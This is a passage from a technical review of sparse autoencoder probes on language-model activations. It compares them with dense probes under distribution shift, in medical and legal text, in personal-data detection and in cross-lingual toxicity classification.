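| Class imbalance | positives from 5% to 95% of the examples | no meaningful improvement at any ratio |
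| Corrupted labels | up to half the training labels flipped | no meaningful improvement at any level |

For corrupted labels, validation scores are unreliable, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression on $h$.

Results were more favourable on one natural dataset with wrong labels, which contains English sentences that people have marked as grammatical or not. A majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single-latent probe matched the vote most often, followed by a 128-latent probe and then logistic regression on $h$. A single latent can fit few of the labellers' mistakes. But its accuracy over all sentences was about the same as that of the other probes, so it must have been less accurate than they were on the undisputed sentences.

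Dictionary width had little effect on the scores. If missing concepts were the main limit on these 113 tasks, SAEs with 1 million latents should have produced clearly better probes than SAEs with 16,000. However, many of the tasks concern common concepts, such as sport, politics or programming languages, which even a small dictionary may cover. Increasing the number of active latents per token helped more, which suggests that the sparser SAEs discard information even about familiar concepts.

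A reader of *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team's summary of the study, objected that the study used only one layer. A concept might have a few clean latents at layer 12 but only many weak traces at layer 20. A dense probe can add up those traces and a k-sparse probe cannot, so testing only layer 20 would favour the dense probe. The reply was that this is possible in principle but the effect is probably not large. The researchers chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which adds to the concern. The answerability results show that the layer can matter a lot, although in that study the better layer helped both kinds of probe.

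### Eight tasks with shifted test data

The quiver test needs validation data that resembles the test data, so it doesn't work under distribution shift. To study shift, Kantamneni and colleagues instead compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on $h$. They used an SAE with about 131,000 latents, of which 114 were active on average, because descriptions of its latents were publicly available. They trained both probes on the ordinary version of each task and tested them on 300 examples from a shifted version.

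| Tasks | What changed in the test |
|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? Does a sentence contain the answer to a question? | more extreme examples from a public benchmark |
| Does the text mention a living room, social security, or a control group? | the language of the text |
| Is this historical figure male, American, a politician? | the form of the names, or cartoon characters in place of historical figures |

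The dense probe generalised better overall. The SAE probe did especially badly on politicians, living rooms, and whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The last concept is close to answerability, so two independent studies have found that SAE probes for this kind of concept can transfer poorly.

The researchers considered two explanations. The SAE probe might use latents that only happened to accompany the concept in the training data, or it might use the right latents but they no longer respond. To test the first, the researchers took the eight latents with the largest difference in means for each of the three tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each latent, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance, having been told to put suspicious ones last. For living rooms, o1 ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and "objects and materials related to scientific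 experiments" last. The researchers then dropped the lowest-ranked latents one by one.

Using one latent instead of eight raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for living rooms and 0.052 for the question-answer task. The paper also prints an increase of 0.077 for politicians, but its conclusion that this task needs all eight latents makes sense only if the change was a decrease. These two gains were small compared with the losses from the shift. For example, the living-room latent's AUROC fell to 0.64 on French prompts. The researchers therefore doubt that accidental patterns are the main problem.

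This procedure resembles the test that Marks considered fair, with o1 in place of the person who inspects the latents. The small gains count against his hope that inspection would make sparse probes transfer well. But o1 saw only the descriptions, and some of them were wrong. The latent that best identified places in Italy, with an AUROC of 0.989, was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". A person or a model deleting latents whose descriptions looked irrelevant would have deleted that one.

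### Accurate labels and inactive latents

Reading latents' descriptions can't solve the selection problem, even when the descriptions are accurate. "Mentions of living rooms" fairly describes the texts that activate the living-room latent. Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, and the latent was more active on the English than on any translation. It was not active at all on the French phrase. If it gave no false alarms, an AUROC of 0.64 means it was active on about 28% of the French positives, perhaps because of related words nearby.

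Translation is a large change, but latents can also miss texts that closely resemble the ones that activate them. A latent's sensitivity is the share of matching texts that activate it. A test devised in 2025 measures sensitivity for thousands of latents. For each latent, a language model is given texts that activate it and writes similar ones, and the test counts how many of the new texts also activate the latent. The test doesn't use a description of the latent, so a bad description can't distort the result.

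Many latents that were easy to interpret had poor sensitivity. Human judges found that the generated texts that failed to activate a latent did resemble the texts that activated it, so poor generated texts don't explain the result. Descriptions based on texts that activate a latent can't reveal poor sensitivity. For example, "rash" may be a good label for a latent even if the latent is inactive on 70% of texts about rashes.

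#### How one latent can absorb another's cases

Low sensitivity can result from the SAE's training objective. Let $p$ be a unit direction for "rash" and $c$ an orthogonal unit direction for "hives", a particular kind of rash. An ordinary rash gives the activation $p$, and hives gives $p + c$. An SAE with two latents could learn either of these codes:

| Text | "Rash" latent follows every rash | "Hives" latent absorbs its own cases |
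|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rash: $p$ | rash 1, hives 0 | rash 1, hives 0 |
| Hives: $p + c$ | rash 1, hives 1 | rash 0, hives 1.41 |

Both codes allow perfect reconstruction. In the second, the "hives" latent adds the direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, so it supplies the rash component as well as its own. Hives therefore needs one active latent instead of two, which lowers an L0 penalty by $\lambda$. Under L1, the sum of the latent values falls from 2 to 1.41. Training thus favours the second code even though its "rash" latent is inactive on hives, a pattern researchers call feature absorption.

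The encoder can produce the second code by giving the "rash" latent the row $p - c$. The latent's raw value is then 1 for an ordinary rash, and 0 both for hives and for a text that involves neither. Reading raw values, as Heindrich and colleagues did, would therefore not recover the missed cases in this example.

Absorption can stay hidden until the mix of texts changes. Suppose a dictionary has latents for both "rash" and "hives", and the "rash" latent always fires on other rashes but never on hives. If hives make up 5% of the rashes on a forum, the "rash" latent catches 95% of the rashes there. If they make up 60% of the rashes in letters from an allergy clinic, it catches 40%. With no false alarms in either dataset, its AUROC falls from 0.975 on the forum to 0.70 on the letters.

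A k-sparse probe can fix this by including the "hives" latent, but selecting latents by difference in means may miss it because hives are rarely mentioned on the forum. The user would need to know in advance that hives matter, or have labelled examples from the clinic.

Heindrich and colleagues suggest a related explanation for their own results, that training split answerability among several narrower latents, partly because the training objective is not well suited to finding general ones. A wider dictionary might make this worse, because it has room for more specific latents, each of which can activate instead of a general one in some cases. This may be one reason why going from 16,000 latents to 1 million improved the probes of Kantamneni and colleagues so little.

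## Medical and legal text

Medical and legal texts use many terms that are rare on the web, so a general dictionary is likely to lack latents for some of their concepts. The training text of both the SAE and the probe determines what a study of such texts can test.

| SAE's training text | Probe's training text | What a good score on medical or legal text shows |
|---|---|---|
| general | general | the probe transfers to the field |
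| general | the field | the general dictionary has latents that are useful in the field |
| the field | the field | a dictionary built for the field is useful there |

Only the design in the top row directly tests whether a probe transfers, and none of the five recent studies of medical and legal text uses it. Two train probes on text from the field itself, using a general SAE. One trains SAEs on medical text but doesn't test a probe, and two take latents from one kind of medical text and apply them to another. Their results still matter for transfer, because a probe trained on forum posts can't detect a side effect in a hospital report if no latent in the dictionary responds to it.

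### Clinical attributes in a general dictionary

In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) tested a public SAE with 65,536 latents for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on the eligibility criteria of 1,000 clinical trials. Experts had marked 167 attributes in these criteria, such as pregnancy, allergy and alcohol abuse. For each attribute, Shen picked the latent that best detected it on half of the trials and scored that latent on the other half. As baselines, Shen ran the same test on a random dictionary of equal size and on the individual entries of $h$.

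| Units | Mean F1 | Attributes with F1 above 0.5 | Attributes with F1 above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.399 | 58 | 28 |
| Random dictionary | 0.221 | 19 | 4 |
| Entries of $h$ | 0.137 | 5 | 0 |

The entries of $h$ probably did worst in part because Shen kept only the two largest per token, to match the SAE's sparsity. A dense probe would use all 4,096 entries, so the bottom row is not evidence about dense probes.

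The dictionary doesn't necessarily lack concepts for the other 109 attributes, because F1 depends heavily on how common an attribute is. Suppose a latent is active on 80% of the trials that have an attribute and on 3% of those that don't, and we score it on 500 trials.

| Trials with the attribute | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 12 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
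| 10 | 8 | about 15 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The latent has an AUROC of about 0.885 in both rows, but the rarer attribute would count among the 109. The cut-off is also too easy for very common attributes. A detector that flags every trial has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the attribute's share $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. This exceeds 0.5 once more than a third of the trials have the attribute, which may explain some of the random dictionary's 19 successes.

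An attribute could also be among the 109 because the dictionary splits it. "Allergy" might be spread over separate latents for penicillin, latex and food, none of which has high recall by itself. The selection step may also have missed a good latent, which is more likely when only a handful of trials have the attribute. Or Llama itself may not represent the attribute clearly. Shen reports no dense probe for these attributes, and without one we can't tell whether the information was in $h$.

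The 58 successes also do not prove that the dictionary has 58 matching latents. For example, a contraception latent could pass as a pregnancy detector because trial criteria often mention the two together. The number of missing concepts could therefore be higher or lower than 109. The 109 attributes are best used as a list for further investigation.

Shen's main task was to predict a clinical trial's outcome from its protocol, such as whether it would finish or stop early. The random dictionary did nearly as well as the trained one. The probe on SAE latents had a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) of 64.8%, compared with 62.9% for the probe on random units. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.2 to 4.9 points. A more flexible SAE probe, which used the latents' values instead of only whether they were active, performed about as well as a dense probe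 on four such tasks.

A probe can predict an outcome by adding up many weak cues, which random units also provide. The attribute test requires a single unit that tracks one attribute, and the trained SAE did clearly better on that test. A good score on a broad medical task is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary covers any particular medical concept.

Descriptions of medical latents also need checking. Shen had a language model describe 11,082 latents that were active often enough in the criteria, then had another model use each description to identify passages that activated the latent. Only 1,772 descriptions passed. Even a latent whose description passed could respond to unexpected text. In a protocol for a rectal cancer trial, the latent described as "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites" was most active on a line about limited legal capacity.

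### Legal factors in a general dictionary

Lawyers compare a new dispute with decided cases by looking for facts that favour one side. CATO, a 1990s computer system for teaching this kind of argument, lists 26 such factors for trade-secret disputes. For example, it helps the plaintiff to have taken security measures, and it helps the defendant if someone could learn the information by reverse engineering the product.

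Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for all 26 factors in three small open models, using public general-purpose SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents. Real cases usually combine several factors, so Zhang and Ashley had a language model write passages of two to four sentences that each centred on one. Two other models checked the labels, and a blind human check agreed with 217 of 220 labels. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without, split about evenly between training and testing.

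They averaged each latent over the tokens of a passage, ranked the latents by how well each separated the training passages, and fitted classifiers to the best latent and to the best five. The table gives the mean AUROC on test passages over the 26 factors, at the middle of the three layers they sampled.

| Classifier | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random latents | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
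| Best latent | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Best five latents | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

Dense probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every factor at their best layer. Single latents did worst on the factor that the defendant had used materials under confidentiality restrictions. The best latent for it in Qwen3-1.7B had an AUROC of 0.861, which rose to 0.970 with five latents. Zhang and Ashley chose the best layer for each factor on the test set, which slightly inflates these individual figures but doesn't affect the means in the table, because those come from a fixed layer.

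The scores are high, but the test passages were fairly similar to the training passages. A simple classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words also separated them almost perfectly. Two of the printed examples of the factor "no security measures" share a sentence about keeping specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. No identical passage appears in both training and testing, but the same procedure generated both sets, so a latent could score well by detecting stock phrases. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge this and propose testing the same classifiers, without refitting, on full judicial opinions. They also propose adding passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording, such as ones where someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures.

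The random baseline is also weak, because five latents picked at random from a general dictionary will often be inactive on every passage about trade secrets. A stricter baseline would select the best five units from a random dictionary, as Shen did with single units. The table shows that the choice of latents matters, but not how much the SAE's training contributed.

Some factors shared their best latent. In Qwen3-1.7B, one latent was the best detector for both "could be reverse engineered" and "the defendant actually reverse engineered it". A lawyer needs to tell these apart, and a probe on that latent alone probably can't do so reliably. The problem has little effect on AUROC because passages about the first factor make up only about 3.5% of the negatives for the second. A latent that confused the two completely would lose less than 0.02 AUROC.

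Legal factors are surely too rare in web text for a general dictionary of 16,384 latents to have one for each. The selected latents more likely track broader ideas, such as reverse engineering or publishing something, which are enough to identify a factor when each short passage in the corpus contains only one. In a real judgment, a latent for reverse engineering could also be active when the court says that nobody attempted it.

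### Training an SAE only on medical text

If a general dictionary uses most of its latents on common material, training on one field should free latents for that field's concepts. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this on medicine in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that SAEs trained on chat data had latents for refusing a request, but SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text did not.

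One study trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 activations from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 195,000 medical question-answer examples (50 million tokens). Across a range of sparsity levels, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance in the activations than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width. Replacing the activations with the medical SAEs' reconstructions also did less damage to the language model's predictions than using Gemma Scope's.

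The comparison controls for the language model, layer, SAE design and number of latents, but it doesn't separate the effect of medical content from that of the format. About 94% of the examples come from one collection of multiple-choice entrance-exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues put all the examples into a uniform layout so that the SAE would need fewer latents for the structure of the text. The Gemma Scope SAEs did not have this advantage. Training a third SAE on the same number of tokens of non-medical exam questions in the same layout would have shown how much of the gain came from the medical content.

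They also don't describe a held-out part of the medical dataset, so the evaluation text may overlap with the training text. Training used each example only about once, which limits memorisation. The figures mainly cover one style of medical text, and an SAE that reconstructs exam questions well may do worse on hospital shorthand.

Example latents support the idea that the medical SAE used more of its dictionary for medicine. One of its latents responded to infectious mononucleosis, another to the femur and another to taste, while the Gemma Scope examples included latents for "often", "used" and the articles "a" and "an". These examples were selected, though, and a latent that responds to medical text doesn't necessarily have a medical meaning. One latent in the medical SAE was active on both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus, but was described as "lapse".

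The reconstruction error is a better clue to missing concepts. If the dictionary can't represent a component of $h$, like gambling in the toy SAE, that component passes unchanged into the error, where a linear function of $h$ can predict it. O'Neill and colleagues fitted a linear map from $h$ to the error and found that it predicted less of the error for the medical SAEs than for Gemma Scope, as one would expect if the medical SAEs had missed fewer directions. Systematic shrinkage of the latent values would also make the error predictable, but they found almost none in either group.

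They did not train a probe for any medical concept. Their results make it plausible that medical SAEs would support better probes in medicine, but don't establish it.

### Average reconstruction and single concepts

The share of variance explained is an average over all tokens and all directions:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(h-\hat{h})}{\text{Var}(h)}$$

If the dictionary lacks a concept that adds an orthogonal component of size $a$ on a small fraction $p$ of tokens, the fraction of variance explained falls by about $p\,a^2/\text{Var}(h)$. For a concept that occurs once in 10,000 tokens, with $a^2$ equal to a tenth of the total variance $\text{Var}(h)$, the drop is 0.00001, or a thousandth of a percentage point.

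An SAE can therefore explain nearly all of the variance on average and still lack many concepts. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the activations of II-Medical-8B, a language model fine-tuned for medicine, and it explained 97.4% of the variance. The remaining 2.6% could come from about 2,600 missing concepts like the one in the example, or from small inaccuracies spread over many common concepts, and the average would be the same in both cases.

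A large improvement in average variance explained is equally ambiguous. If most of a medical SAE's advantage comes from reconstructing option letters and answer lines, variance explained can rise sharply without any new latent for a disease. Measuring how much the reconstructions damage the language model's predictions has the same limitation, because that measure is also averaged over tokens.

To check one concept, we can measure how much of the difference between texts with and without it survives reconstruction. Let $w$ be the weights of a dense probe for the concept, and let bars denote means over positive and negative texts:

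$$\rho = \frac{w \cdot (\bar{\hat{h}}^{+} - \bar{\hat{h}}^{-})}{w \cdot (\bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-})}$$

The SAE preserves the full average difference when $\rho$ is 1 and removes it when $\rho$ is 0. In the toy SAE, with each concept's own direction as $w$ and a zero vector as the negative, $\rho$ is 1 for rash and 0 for gambling. It is 0.36 for sunburn because the overlapping "rash" latent restores part of the difference. Related latents can therefore produce a middling or even high $\rho$, and detecting this requires a test that varies those related concepts.

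Poor average reconstruction doesn't prove that concepts are missing either, as the SAE with shuffled dictionary directions showed.

### From hospital notes to patients' questions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues came closest to moving a detector between kinds of text. They used about 8,600 discharge summaries, the notes a hospital writes when a patient leaves. Professional coders had assigned each stay a main diagnosis code from ICD-9, a standard classification of diseases. The study grouped these codes into 17 chapters, such as infections or digestive diseases, and examined 11 Qwen and Gemma models, mostly with public general-purpose SAEs.

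For each chapter, the researchers chose latents using half of the notes and tested them on the other half. At the best layer, the best single latent had an AUROC of 0.80–0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70–0.90 in the Gemma models. Dense probes reached 0.90–0.93 in 10 of the 11 models. Good scores are unsurprising because the chapters are so broad. The researchers chose broad categories partly because the latents might not distinguish specific diagnoses.

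They took several precautions against misleading scores. Notes from one patient often resemble each other, so they repeated the test on one model with all of a patient's notes in the same half. The AUROC barely changed, at 0.877. They also counted how many of a chapter's ten best latents were active on other kinds of text:

| Text | Active latents out of ten, Qwen models |
|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis, such as "acute myocardial infarction" | 2.0–2.7 |
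| Title of the chapter | 1.3–2.9 |
| Discharge notes from the neighbouring chapter | 0.3–0.6 |
| Short sentences about sport, food or geography | at most 0.016 |

The low count on neighbouring notes is the most useful result, because those notes have the same length and style as the positives. The researchers also give a figure of ten out of ten for a chapter's own notes, but they assumed it based on how they chose the latents. It can't be true of every note, because a latent active on every note in its chapter and on only 6% of the others would have an AUROC of at least 0.94, higher than any they report for a Qwen model.

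They count the weak response to bare diagnoses as a strength because it shows that the latents respond to a clinical story and not just to a disease name, but for a probe that has to work on new text, it is a warning. "Acute myocardial infarction" is a clear mention of heart disease, yet most of the latents chosen on discharge notes don't respond to it. A probe built on them could miss the diagnosis in a referral form that contains little else.

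Another check compared two dictionaries. The researchers subtracted the average code of the other notes from that of a chapter's notes and decoded the result into a direction. They did this for II-Medical-8B with the new SAE and with a public one trained on its parent model. The two directions had a mean cosine of 0.835. However, decoding is linear, so each direction is just the difference between average reconstructions:

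$$D(\bar{z}^{+} - \bar{z}^{-}) = \bar{\hat{h}}^{+} - \bar{\hat{h}}^{-}$$

Any two SAEs that reconstruct $h$ well will produce similar directions, even if their latents divide the information differently. Agreement between the directions is therefore evidence that the model has a direction for each chapter, but not that the two dictionaries have matching latents.

The researchers then added these directions to the models' activations and asked the models which chapter a note belonged to. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the probability of the right answer rose by 0.069, from 0.376 to 0.445. About 0.044 of this increase remained after subtracting the effect of random directions of the same size. The effect was much weaker in several Gemma models and disappeared in one of the largest. The models therefore appear to use these directions to some extent, which makes it less likely that the directions track only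 an accidental feature of the notes.

The transfer test applied the detectors to patients' questions without refitting them. In the Qwen models, they kept 45–86% of their advantage over guessing. An AUROC of 0.88, which is 0.38 above guessing, would fall to between 0.67 and 0.83. The detectors clearly did better than chance, even though patients' questions differ in author, vocabulary and purpose from the text used to fit them. But both kinds of text are medical, and the range alone doesn't show whether sparse detectors kept more of their accuracy than dense ones, which may also do worse on patients' questions.

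The labels are also uncertain. From the seventh chapter on, the published list pairs names with the wrong codes. For instance, it lists 390–459 as diseases of the sense organs, but ICD-9 uses those codes for the circulatory system. If the researchers grouped notes by code, the wrong names don't affect the scores on notes, because each group contains the same notes whatever its name. If they labelled patients' questions by chapter name, the mismatch could have lowered the transfer scores.

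### Medical latents on five unseen collections

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested how far medical latents carry over to other medical collections. They studied search engines that use an embedding model to turn each question or passage into a single vector, then return the passages closest to the question. They trained TopK SAEs on these vectors for CURE, a collection of about 245,000 passages from the biomedical literature. They also trained the SAEs to give matching questions and passages similar codes. They then applied the SAEs, unchanged, to five other collections.

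The table shows search quality with Google's Gemini embeddings, on a scale where 100 means the top ten results are in the ideal order. The last three collections differ most from CURE because their questions come from online forums.

| Representation | CURE | NFCorpus | MIRIAD | Bioinformatics | Biology | Medical Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 52.8 | 42.2 | 84.9 | 51.4 | 32.9 | 52.5 |
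| SAE, 256 active latents | 59.9 | 37.4 | 80.5 | 44.8 | 26.4 | 47.9 |
| SAE, 3,072 active latents | 62.1 | 37.7 | 84.4 | 46.5 | 22.7 | 38.7 |

Training on CURE improved results on CURE and worsened them on every other collection. The sparser code lost much less on Medical Sciences, and somewhat less on Biology, than the code with 3,072 active latents. This fits the argument that limited capacity helps transfer, though sparsity itself may not be the reason. A version with neither sparsity nor extra latents often did about as well as the SAE with 256 active latents, so Bouchacourt and Brison attribute the difference to capacity in general.

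They also checked whether the latents kept their meaning on other collections. A language model described each latent from the CURE texts that activated it most, and a second copy of the model used only that description to predict whether the latent would be active on other texts. With a general-purpose embedding model and 64 active latents, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.44 on new CURE texts and between 0.23 and 0.33 on the other collections, so the descriptions were still informative there, but less so. Five medical experts did much better, getting 27 of 30 predictions right when their answers were averaged, but they judged latents drawn from the 60 with the best scores.

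A latent can be narrower than its description suggests. In one failed search for the laboratory monitoring newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A, the passage with the answer ranked 23rd. It recommended checking blood lipids and liver function every three months, but the "laboratory" and "surveillance" latents were both at zero on it, apparently because it contained neither "laboratory" nor "monitoring". A passage about acne patients, which used such words repeatedly, ranked fourth. Both latents came from medical training text, so training on text from the field doesn't prevent a latent from depending on particular words.

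### What a direct test would require

A direct test would be to train a sparse probe on general text, such as forum posts that do or don't mention a side effect, fix its latents, weights and threshold, and then run it on hospital reports. The negative reports would mention the same drugs and symptoms but no side effect. A dense probe trained on the same posts would also need to be tested on these reports, since a drop in the sparse probe's score could otherwise mean only that the reports are harder to classify. With 200 positives and 200 negatives, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02, which is small enough to detect a large failure.

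Until someone tests this directly, the best evidence on how probes transfer to medical or legal text comes from shifts within general text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dense probes generalised better overall than sparse autoencoder probes under those shifts. Specialist vocabulary could widen the gap, because a dense probe can still use directions that a general dictionary lacks. But the gap might be small for concepts expressed in common words, such as pregnancy, because a general dictionary may already have a suitable latent for them.

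## Cases in which sparse probes transferred well

In a 2025 study, a probe on SAE latents clearly beat dense probes when all were trained on artificial messages and tested on real ones. Two other studies found useful transfer but give less information about how SAE probes compare with dense ones.

### Personal data in customer messages

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agent before other systems processed them. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the detector the two companies built. They could not train it on customers' real personal data, so a language model wrote the training messages. The real messages, in English and Japanese, varied more in format and length than these and contained a different mix of personal data.

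The probe uses layer 12 activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that processes the same messages alongside the agent's main model. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on English and Japanese web text. The probe labels each token as a name, address, phone number, email address or none of these, so it needs no pooling.

Recall mattered most, because a missed phone number could reach an outside company, while a false alarm only removes a harmless word. Goodfire measured recall over whole items by exact match, where the probe must flag exactly the right tokens, and by partial match, where it must flag at least half of them as personal data of any kind. Flagging four tokens of a five-token address would count as a partial match. A detector that flagged every token would have perfect partial-match recall, so the F1 scores Goodfire also reports are a necessary check.

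Goodfire tried logistic regression and two classifiers built from decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests, each to a single input. A random forest combines many independent trees, while XGBoost builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The random forest worked best on the sparse code, and XGBoost on $h$. Goodfire also tested attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, and a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model.

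The SAE probe had higher recall than the dense probes and all the attention probes, and its recall held up considerably better on the real messages. Goodfire charts the recalls before and after the shift, but its text gives only the ranking. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe on exact matches and beat it on partial ones. The SAE probe's F1 was 96%, against 51% for Llama 3.1 8B when prompted to find the personal data itself. This gap shows that prompting leaves much of the model's information unused, but it isn't evidence for the SAE, because a dense probe has access to the same information.

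The tree-based classifiers may have favoured the SAE because each split in a tree tests only one input. Suppose personal names shift $h$ by six standard deviations along a direction spread evenly over its 4,096 entries, and the other variation is equal and independent in every entry. Each entry then shifts by only $6/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.09$ standard deviations, so a split on one entry separates names from other tokens with about 52% accuracy. If a latent's encoder row points along that direction, a split on the latent's raw value is about 99.9% accurate. Logistic regression on $h$ could do equally well because it takes a weighted sum of all the entries. Goodfire found that XGBoost did better than logistic regression on $h$, but does not say whether it compared them on synthetic or real messages.

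The SAE can't fully explain the result, since one of the attention probes also used latents and did worse than the random forest. Goodfire suggests other reasons its results differ from earlier ones. The shift may have been larger, the task concerned individual tokens, and much of the text was Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. Its dictionary was also smaller, with eight latents per entry of $h$ compared with 32 in most earlier work, and Goodfire expects larger dictionaries to split concepts more finely.

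Further tests support the language explanation better than the dictionary one. On text like the training data, SAE probes beat dense probes in Japanese and in the mixed setting, but not in English alone. The Japanese SAE had 32 latents per entry, so the advantage there did not require a small dictionary, but that comparison also used a different language model and SAE design. When Goodfire trained the probes with up to half of the personal-data tokens mislabeled, SAE probes still generally did better than dense probes, even in English.

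These results come from Goodfire, which sells interpretability software and services and, in *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, presents Rakuten as a customer of its Ember platform. Goodfire also reports the cases in which DeBERTa did as well or better, which makes its account more credible. But the show notes to Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with two Goodfire employees, list personal data among the tasks for which latents sometimes do worse than raw activations. The Rakuten result is therefore good evidence that an SAE probe can outperform the alternatives in practice, but weaker evidence that it will do so on another company's messages.

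### Toxic text in other languages

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, trained classifiers to recognise toxic text in one language and tested them in others. They used Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope SAEs. Their classifier doesn't select a few latents in advance. It adds up each latent's values over all tokens and replaces the sum with 1 if it exceeds 1, and with 0 otherwise:

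$$b_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_t z_{t,i} > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A logistic regression then uses all the resulting ones and zeros. Converting the sums to ones and zeros could help with transfer when a latent responds more weakly in a new language. If an "insult" latent sums to 8 on an English text and 3 on its Spanish equivalent, both become 1, whereas in a classifier using the sums, the latent would contribute much less to the Spanish text's score. However, many small stray values in a long text can also add up to more than 1.

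Across the text classification tasks, this method did about as well as keeping only each token's 20 or 50 largest latent values before summing them. Binarizing those shortened lists could make the results worse. Wider dictionaries also gave lower average scores, especially without binarization.

The table gives F1 scores for the 9-billion-parameter base model. The last column shows the overlap between the 20 most important latents for English and the 20 most important for the test language, calculated as the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in either.

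| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on the test language | Overlap of top latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 0.061 |

The English classifier worked well on Russian and poorly on Chinese. The English and Russian lists share about eight of their 20 latents (an overlap of 0.237), while the English and Chinese lists share about two (0.061). Transfer was better where the overlap was larger, which is expected if shared latents carry the concept between languages. With only four languages, the pattern is suggestive at most.

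Gallifant and colleagues got F1 scores of 0.708 for German and 0.593 for Chinese when they used texts translated into English, almost the same as without translation, so foreign wording may not have caused most of the loss. The collections may have differed in their sources or in what annotators counted as toxic, or the translation may have softened the insults.

According to the paper's abstract, SAE features outperform both baselines, a dense probe on the last token and a classifier on word frequencies. In the toxicity tests, the advantage over the dense probe depends on which results one averages. In one summary, F1 is 0.85–0.90 for the SAE classifier and 0.80–0.85 for the dense probe. In a fuller table, which covers three layers of two models with and without translation, the SAE classifier ranges from 0.013 behind the dense probe to 0.014 ahead.

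This near-tie is not encouraging for the SAE, because its classifier used every token while the dense probe used only the last, and an insult can appear anywhere in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues had already found that much of an apparent SAE advantage disappeared once the dense probe also pooled across tokens, so a pooled dense probe might have scored higher than the SAE here.

#### From a small model to a larger one

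Gallifant and colleagues also report transfer between model sizes, but they trained a new classifier each time. They gave questions to the 9-billion-parameter chat model and used GPT-4o-mini to mark its answers as correct or incorrect. They then trained a classifier to predict those marks from a 2-billion-parameter model's latents on the same questions.

F1 exceeded 0.80 with the correct background passage. Removing or altering the passage lowered F1 by about 20 points. The small model's latents predicted the larger model's success about as well as the larger model's own latents, and generally better than dense probes.

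The small model can do this without representing anything about the larger one. Questions about obscure people are harder for both models, so a classifier that recognises obscure names would work with either model's latents. There is also little sign of a general concept of answering correctly among the top latents. For the 2-billion-parameter model, most are described as relating to computer code, and for the 9-billion-parameter base model they include cooking ingredients and physical exercise. The classifier may have combined many loosely related latents to identify the easier questions.

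### Scientific papers from later years

An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct the activation at each token, so it gains from latents for particular words and punctuation as well as for subjects. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, changed the training task to favour subjects. They averaged the activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an SAE, called Cross-Chunk, to predict the average of a neighbouring passage. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the averages for two neighbouring passages and $\hat{y}$ is the SAE's output, the main part of the loss is

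$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{y}(\mu_A)-\mu_B\|^2 + \|\hat{y}(\mu_B)-\mu_A\|^2\right)$$

Two passages about a volcano may have few words in common, so a "volcano" latent helps predict one from the other, while a latent for one particular phrase usually does not. Wang and colleagues compared Cross-Chunk with four other SAEs. BatchTopK reconstructs individual tokens, and Temporal does the same while encouraging neighbouring tokens to have similar codes. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average of its own passage, and Joint-Chunk combines that task with Cross-Chunk's task of predicting the neighbouring passage. All five had 65,536 latents and were trained on Qwen3.5-9B-Base activations from the same billion tokens of the Pile.

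For each SAE, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the codes of papers from arXiv, a public archive of scientific papers, to identify which of eight fields a paper belonged to. They tested it on papers first submitted in 2023 or later. Cross-Chunk did best, with an accuracy of 82.9%, where guessing would give 12.5%. In a related test, each later paper took the majority field of the ten earlier papers with the most similar codes:

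| SAE | Accuracy on later papers |
|---|---|
| Cross-Chunk | 0.774 |
| BatchTopK | 0.745 |
| Temporal | 0.744 |
| Mean-Chunk | 0.736 |

These comparisons are between SAEs, so they don't show whether a dense probe would have classified the later papers better.

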